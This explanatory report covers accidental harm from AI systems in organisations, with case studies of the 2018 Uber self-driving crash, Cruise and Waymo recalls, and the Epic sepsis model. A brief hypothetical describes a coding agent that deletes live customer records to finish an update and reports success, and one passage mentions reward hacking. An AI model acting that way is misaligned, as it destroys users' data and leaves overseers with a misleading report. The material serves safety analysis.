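# Accidental Harm from AI Systems in Organisations: Causes, Cases and Likelihood

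## What counts as an AI accident, and how organisations cause one

An AI accident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm. In early 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, collided with an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise had expanded into the city without training its cars enough on such buses, according to Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who spoke at the workshop on which the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) is based.

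Nobody at Cruise wanted a crash, but people there decided when the cars were ready and where they would drive. The organisation that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer) make decisions like these, and Cruise was both. Research on how such decisions go wrong is much older than AI, and most of its ideas come from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and spaceflight.

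### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, announced its definitions of AI incidents and hazards in *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the full wording. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, where harm could have happened but did not.

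The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI harms, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is therefore enough, and a near miss can be an incident. For a near miss to qualify, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked.

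When the worker cuts the power, what ends is therefore a hazard under the OECD's wording but an incident under the database's, so totals from the two measure different things. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts also mix reporting habits with the amount of AI use and the rate of harm. The OECD's distinction is more useful for studying causes. It reserves "incident" for events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to actual harm, and uses "near miss" for events that stopped short of harm.

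Both definitions of an incident cover intended and unintended harm. An accident is an incident in which no person intended the harm. Similarly, one set of tags in the AI Incident Database lists "accident" as a value under "probable level of intent".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use a narrower definition, describing accident risks as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". That excludes accidents in which every component behaves as specified, such as the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as expected. The onboard software interpreted those signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The legs, software and engines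 all met their requirements, but the craft crashed because the designers had not accounted for how the parts would interact.

Calling something an accident does not clear anyone of blame, though people disagree about this. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk from AI, took the post to mean that a negligent disaster is not an accident. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that when a company has released a product, "accident" seems to invite blame. His example was the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. Shah granted that in other settings the word suggests nobody was at fault. A definition based on intent avoids the argument because it leaves negligence for a court or an investigator to decide separately.

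### Misuse, misalignment and structural harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. The system may work perfectly, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a victim's relative. Perset and Aranda also use the term "unintentional misuse", but if nobody meant any harm, the result is an accident.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the standard example, a system trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from a numerical reward. Such a system may exploit a flaw in its environment to reach an impossibly high score, which satisfies the reward as specified but isn't what the designer wanted.

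Some harms fit none of these classes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term "structural" for harms that arise when AI changes the conditions under which people compete, even if every system works and nobody misuses one. They compare this to the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and fully or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped to cause a war few of them had wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI could lead to monopolies, loss of privacy and less stable nuclear deterrence.

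*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of AI catastrophe in much the same way, into malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and "rogue AIs", and matches organisational risks with accidents. This classification fails even in a fairly ordinary case.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, to get a stalled software update running. The agent finds that some old customer records are blocking the update. It deletes them, the update runs, and the agent reports success.

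No one wanted the records deleted, so this is an accident. It is also misalignment, because the agent pursued only a finished update, while its users also wanted to keep their customer records. Someone at the company had granted the agent's permissions, meaning the actions its credentials allow it to take and the data they allow it to reach, and these included deleting live records. If the company had skipped an approval step to keep up with a rival, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would point to the competition as well. Atherton and McGregor's categories of misuse, failure and security overlap in the same way, and they call them "analytical aids rather than mutually exclusive record types".

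The labels overlap because "accident" refers to what people intended, while "misalignment" refers to what the system was pursuing. Only accident and misuse exclude each other. Whether accidents are more or less common than misalignment therefore depends on how one classifies cases like the deleted records. The classification matters less for prevention, because narrower permissions would have saved the records whatever the agent was pursuing.

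### Three sources inside organisations

A deployment error is a mistake in releasing, configuring, connecting or updating a system, such as granting the excessive permissions described above. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting replies. During a code cleanup, someone flipped the sign of the reward, a change of about one character, so training favoured whatever it had previously discouraged. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. Nothing halted the run, which was arguably a more serious fault than the coding error.

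Misaligned incentives are a problem with what people gain and lose, and are distinct from misaligned AI. Those who profit from an early release often do not bear the harm if it goes badly. At the National Academies workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society gave the example of a chatbot that New York City deployed to explain the law to businesses. The chatbot gave wrong answers that put employees' and renters' rights at risk. Those people had no automatic remedy, and would have had to find out which law an employer or landlord was breaking before filing a complaint.

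Incentives also affect what an organisation knows about itself. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop that rewarding workers for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents. The pressure can also come from inside the organisation. Leveson and colleagues recount that, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while its managers were saying that safety came first.

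Testing is weak when it leaves out conditions that the system will meet in use. Cruise's buses are a clear example. But some faults are hard to find even with effort. Williams and Yampolskiy describe experiments in which researchers trained a system against disturbances chosen by an adversary and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. A system can therefore pass many trials with random disturbances and still fail badly after release. Adaptive controllers, industrial control systems of the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted themselves as they ran, are an older example. A controller could behave well for a long time and then oscillate violently, because steady running had given it too little information to keep its internal model accurate. Designers could not predict the failure because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

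These sources make each other worse. An organisation under pressure to release tends to test less, so a configuration mistake is more likely to reach the public.

### Latent conditions and layered safeguards

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the psychologist James Reason's view that a major accident has one direct "active failure" and several "latent failures" in the background. A latent failure, or more generally a latent condition, is a weakness already present in an organisation that does no harm until something else goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues note that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed valve positions. The tag made no difference until the night when operators needed to see that a valve was closed.

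Organisations protect themselves with several safeguards in a row, which engineers call defence in depth. James Reason compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes as opening and closing at random. Harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The arithmetic behind this is attractive. Take three checks on a new AI system, each of which misses 1 fault in 10. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

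0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that some shared cause disables all three checks 5% of the time. Perhaps they all rely on the same test data, or the same deadline cuts all of them short. The rest of the time they work as before. The chance of a miss becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051.

With the shared cause, about 5% of faults get past all three checks, some fifty times as many as if the checks failed independently. Adding a fourth check of the same kind, open to the same shared cause, would lower the figure only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Cutting the chance of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.1%.

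Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks* describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms aboard an aircraft that broke up in the air. The break-up defeated two of the mechanisms and the fall disengaged another. Leveson and colleagues cite the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, whose joints had a primary and a backup rubber seal, called O-rings. The primary seal's failure led the backup to fail too. The backup had also reassured the people deciding whether to launch in cold weather, which contributed to their decision to go ahead.

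AI gives organisations new ways to make this mistake. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions, though their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often the techniques fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write, defend and test the same piece of software. If the models come from the same source, the others are prone to overlook the kinds of flaw that one is prone to introduce. The paper also cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore catch few additional flaws.

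### The dispute over whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no set of safeguards would be enough for some technologies. He developed this view, now known as normal accident theory, after Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory rests on two properties of a system, which PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) explains for readers in health care. A system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and tightly coupled when steps follow each other too closely to allow a pause. According to the theory, small faults in a system with both properties will eventually combine in a way that nobody understands in time. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they may be rare. He thought extra safeguards would not solve the problem because they make the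 system more complex.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, studied organisations that would be expected to have disasters but mostly had not. They looked at aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. The staff worried constantly about failure, distrusted simple explanations and let people close to the work make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Much of this is part of safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in daily work.

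Examples alone could not settle the argument, because a long list of near misses with nuclear weapons can be evidence of either luck or effective safeguards. Leveson and colleagues, who work in systems engineering, think both schools made mistakes.

Critics of Perrow point to the accident record. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He placed manufacturing at the safe end, but oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The critics also object that he sorted whole industries, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple each design. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes.

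Their case against the high-reliability school is at least as damaging. Its researchers picked organisations with good safety records and then credited those records to whatever the organisations did. The organisations also had unusual advantages, because they understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was almost their whole purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather and lose little by it, but few companies with a product to sell can suspend work so easily.

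Williams and Yampolskiy, who apply both schools to AI, report an attempt to reconcile them by treating each as describing a different stage in an organisation's history. An organisation may start out with excellent procedures, but a good record then makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts from the written rules because shortcuts save effort. On this view, the high-reliability school describes the organisation while it resists the drift. Perrow describes what happens after the drift has gone far, when an emergency suddenly demands close coordination that the staff can no longer manage. This account is plausible and probably fits many accidents, but it is easier to apply after an accident than to use to predict one.

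### What Hendrycks and co-authors took from the dispute

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on both schools. They accept Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems will happen, and conclude that AI developers should put much of their effort into stopping an accident from becoming a catastrophe. They think the problem is worse for AI than for nuclear power, because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. They also adopt the high-reliability school's study of near misses, open reporting of mistakes and strong safety culture, but they caution that these practices are "not a panacea".

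They also argue that disasters can happen without competition. The Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people, and neither had a commercial rival. Their third example, Challenger, fits the argument less well. The space race had largely faded by 1986, but by their own account NASA's culture had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety, so pressure to deliver can evidently come from inside an organisation.

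They advise AI companies to have outside "red teams" attack a system before release, appoint a chief risk officer, and employ internal auditors who report to the board. They also argue that developers should have to show that a system is safe before training or releasing it. Their design principles include redundancy, loose coupling, and making systems fail in the least harmful way available.

It is uncertain how much of this would work for AI. The evidence for high-reliability practices comes from organisations with stable, well-understood technology, which AI developers don't have. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. There is a stronger case for staged release, in which a company gives access to a few users first and widens it gradually. This limits how many people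 a fault can reach, and gives the company some of the operating experience that air traffic controllers had and AI developers lack.

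## The 2018 Uber self-driving crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if that system failed.

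The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) gave the NTSB the car's recorded data, so the report's account of the last few seconds is unusually detailed. ATG changed much of the software within months, and the case is now historical evidence of how one company tested its cars.

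### The last six seconds

The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary.

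Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The car's data show that the software reclassified Herzberg repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
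| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and moving along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
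| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; delay ends, alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but the software discarded its record of that movement each time it changed her classification. Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to record a few positions, it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist, which was to travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough, because ATG had not given pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

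The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or for increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed its response for one second, which ATG called "action suppression", so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within ATG's limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, but it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

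A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that even without the one-second delay, a car obeying ATG's braking limits would probably have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. The car was about 73 feet from her 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 87 feet at ATG's limit of 0.71 g, and about 68 feet at 0.92 g, which the police found the car could manage on that road. ATG's limit on how fast braking could increase was even more restrictive, because reaching full permitted braking would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. The best chance of avoiding the crash was in the previous four seconds, when the software kept losing track of where she was going.

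### The disabled brakes and the distracted operator

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. ATG and Volvo told the NTSB that Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

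Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, so the system didn't have to stop it completely. The simulations were Volvo's own and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a closed course.

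Vasquez looked down towards the centre console about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time.

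The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The explanation is hard to reconcile with press reports, cited in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), that ATG's cars had recently needed a human to intervene every one to three miles. On this trip, though, the system had been driving for 19 minutes without a break.

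### Decisions at ATG

Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat and the other logged events on a laptop. ATG then installed a tablet that made logging easier, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified logging, but the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. There was also no second person to spot a hazard or object if the operator used a phone.

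ATG had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, and retrained nine and dismissed nine. Having found so many violations with so few checks, ATG should have suspected that it was missing others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash, and she had earned a reward for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

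ATG employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. ATG also applied its drug-testing policy sporadically, and it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

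The treatment of jaywalkers is the clearest sign that nobody was considering the risks together. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. ATG even trained operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, but its software had no goal for a pedestrian who crossed in the middle of a block.

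ATG said it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Needless hard braking can cause a crash, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system under development. But it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only reduce the harm from a crash. ATG may also have had a commercial motive. Macrae cites press reports that ATG set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. The company reportedly wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018.

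Many of these decisions could be defended individually, but together they removed most of the layered safeguards around an unfinished system, leaving Uber to rely on one person's attention instead.

### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car's self-driving software. The reason it gave was that her own phone had kept her "visually distracted throughout the trip". It named three contributing factors at ATG:

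1. inadequate safety risk assessment procedures
2. ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
3. a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It called all three a consequence of ATG's "inadequate safety culture". It also found that two other factors contributed: the impaired pedestrian crossed the avenue outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which can affect perception and judgement.

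The NTSB does not assign blame, so the order of this list does not rank blame. Most of the agency's findings and recommendations concern ATG and the regulators. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected in a separate statement to calling the crash an accident, because it was "predictable and avoidable". It was still an accident in the sense that nobody intended the harm.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

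Carl Macrae, of Nottingham University Business School, reanalysed the crash to find patterns that might recur in other AI systems. He examined 48 documents, including NTSB files, Uber's safety reviews and 23 press reports, and sorted the weaknesses he found into five sources of risk.

Structural risks arise from the way parts of a system depend on each other. In Tempe, unstable classification prevented the software from predicting the pedestrian's path, so the car took no early action. By the time the software detected the danger, its rules prevented it from braking hard. ATG could also put new software on public roads without first requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests, so a programming weakness could quickly lead to dangerous driving.

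Macrae's organisational sources include the absence of effective regulation and weak arrangements for catching errors, such as the single operator, the missing safety plan and the lack of any alert when the one-second delay began. His technological sources are the limits of the machine itself. ATG's software was immature, discarded useful data and could not brake hard when a collision was certain, and the simpler Volvo system that might have compensated was off.

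Epistemic sources are gaps in what an organisation knows about its own system. According to the press reports, several near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, were not reviewed for days. A manager warned that the fleet had grown too large for the available staff to study such events, and a few days before the crash advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". ATG also reportedly neglected computer simulation, which could have tested the software without endangering anyone.

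Cultural sources are shared values and assumptions. ATG's leaders reportedly focused on how many miles its cars drove, a poor measure of whether the technology was improving. Uber's former chief executive had said in 2016 that the company would not survive unless it was among the first to market. Staff had no authority to ground the cars over a safety concern, and the whole programme was based on the assumption that people could stay vigilant for hours.

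Macrae mainly adds to the NTSB's account by connecting these sources of risk. ATG reportedly removed the second operator partly because it wanted more miles, and suppressed braking partly because it wanted a comfortable ride. This is plausible, but it is the part of Macrae's account that relies most on anonymous sources in the press. The categories also overlap. The one-second delay appears under structural, organisational and technological risk, so the framework works better as a checklist than as a way of counting causes.

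Macrae calls the framework provisional, since it comes from one crash. It doesn't compare ATG with companies that had similar weaknesses but no deaths, so it cannot show which weaknesses mattered most. His most useful recommendation is that a company should run no more tests than it can learn from, which ATG could have done by driving fewer cars.

### Why prosecutors charged the operator and not the company

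The local prosecutor had a potential conflict of interest, so the attorney's office in another Arizona county, Yavapai, reviewed the case. In March 2019 it found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, but recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have seen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the finding did not exonerate Uber (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The company had already settled with Herzberg's family.

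Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, while her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone, not at the show playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

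The difference in treatment probably reflects rules and evidence more than who contributed most to the death. Vasquez's lapse was one person's conduct, recorded on video, and broke an explicit company rule. Uber's failings were spread across many decisions and people, and few rules applied to them. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so disabling Volvo's system broke none of them. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing self-driving cars or to explain how they would keep operators attentive.

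Critics think this outcome put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control, argued in MIT Technology Review that safety drivers have little influence over the technology they supervise. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* cites decades of research showing that people perform badly when a machine suddenly hands over control. That research explains only part of this crash. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond usefully, but an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg long before then. Elish's criticism is stronger, because ATG chose to depend on one person's vigilance and then hardly checked that she was paying attention.

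### What Uber changed

ATG stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. ATG resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, with a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The Volvo system now stayed on. ATG had solved the problems that had justified disabling it by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. ATG's engineers also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could increase. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for jaywalking. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash,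 the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. ATG reported no increase in false alarms, though only at the new, lower speeds.

ATG also created a separate safety department, gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing, and planned a full safety management system by 2024. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, so it is unknown whether the reforms would have lasted under Uber. Arizona had not introduced an approval process for self-driving tests when the NTSB published its findings.

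### Cruise and Waymo

By 2023, some companies were carrying passengers in cars with nobody behind the wheel. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Prosecutors did act against Cruise, but over a false report to federal investigators that left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving the report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

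Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since issued a series of recalls. These are usually software changes, so the cars rarely need to go to a workshop. In 2025 it issued one recall after its cars hit gates and chains, and another after they drove past stopped school buses.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, which washed it into a creek. Nobody was hurt. The car had detected the flooded road but continued at a lower speed (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). As in Tempe, the sensors detected the hazard, but the system did not respond properly. According to the recall documents, on faster roads the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water (quoted in ABC7 News, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*). Waymo restricted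 where its cars could drive in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, and ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every recalled vehicle had the fault. A shared fault puts the whole fleet at risk, though a single update can correct it in every car. Recalls show whether a type of failure comes back, but not how often the cars crash per mile. On 30 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

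## Medical AI: a sepsis alarm and a surgical navigation tool

Failures of medical software can be harder to notice than the crash in Tempe, because the patients are already ill and some would have got worse anyway. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, before an independent study at one hospital system found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

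Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its early symptoms are vague, but early treatment matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

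Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, and the sepsis model comes with it. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score. It produced a new score every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

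### What the 2021 study found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran what they described as the first independent test of the model. External validation means testing a model on data from a place or population other than the one it was built on. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. For each stay, they checked whether the model had given a warning and whether the patient had developed sepsis under criteria based partly on federal definitions.

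Their main measure was the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documents and earlier studies with its customers had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the model's AUC was 0.63.

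An AUC does not tell a hospital how many alarms to expect. Michigan Medicine had chosen an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the study's counts work out at:

- 66 stays with sepsis (2,552 of 38,455)
- 181 stays with an alert (6,971)
- 22 stays with both (843)

The model therefore missed 66 − 22 = 44 cases and raised 181 − 22 = 159 false alarms, about seven for each true one. Staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

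The model still did better than chance, catching 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis. If its alerts had gone to patients at random, they would have reached about 12. But clinicians gave antibiotics on time to about 17 of those 22. An alert could have brought treatment forward only for the other 5 or so, which is one patient for every 38 flagged.

The Michigan study compared the model's predictions with diagnoses and did not measure deaths. Clinicians will have recognised many of the 44 missed cases without the model. Dutta and colleagues knew of one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They considered it weak evidence, because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. The Michigan study therefore documents a hazard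 under the OECD's definitions, and how many patients the model harmed, if any, remains uncertain.

### Why the model did worse than Epic had reported

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, blamed the way Epic had labelled its training data. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, but billing practices vary between hospitals. It dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had just prescribed them. This makes the model look accurate in a test but gives the doctor no new information.

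The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan that measured how much this mattered. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used its scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they used scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The hospital and the model were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the model was relying on clinicians' suspicions.

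Patients also differ between hospitals and change over time. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The 2021 study could not separate the effect of different patients from the labelling problem, because both its patients and its definition of sepsis differed from Epic's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it scored the original model at four health systems using a single definition. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a hospital at the top of that range could have been fairly satisfied with software that was failing elsewhere.

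The false alarms may also have caused harm. Staff who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to them and may then ignore true ones too, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The 2021 study based its conclusion about alarm fatigue on the number of alerts and did not measure how staff reacted, so the size of the effect at Michigan is unknown.

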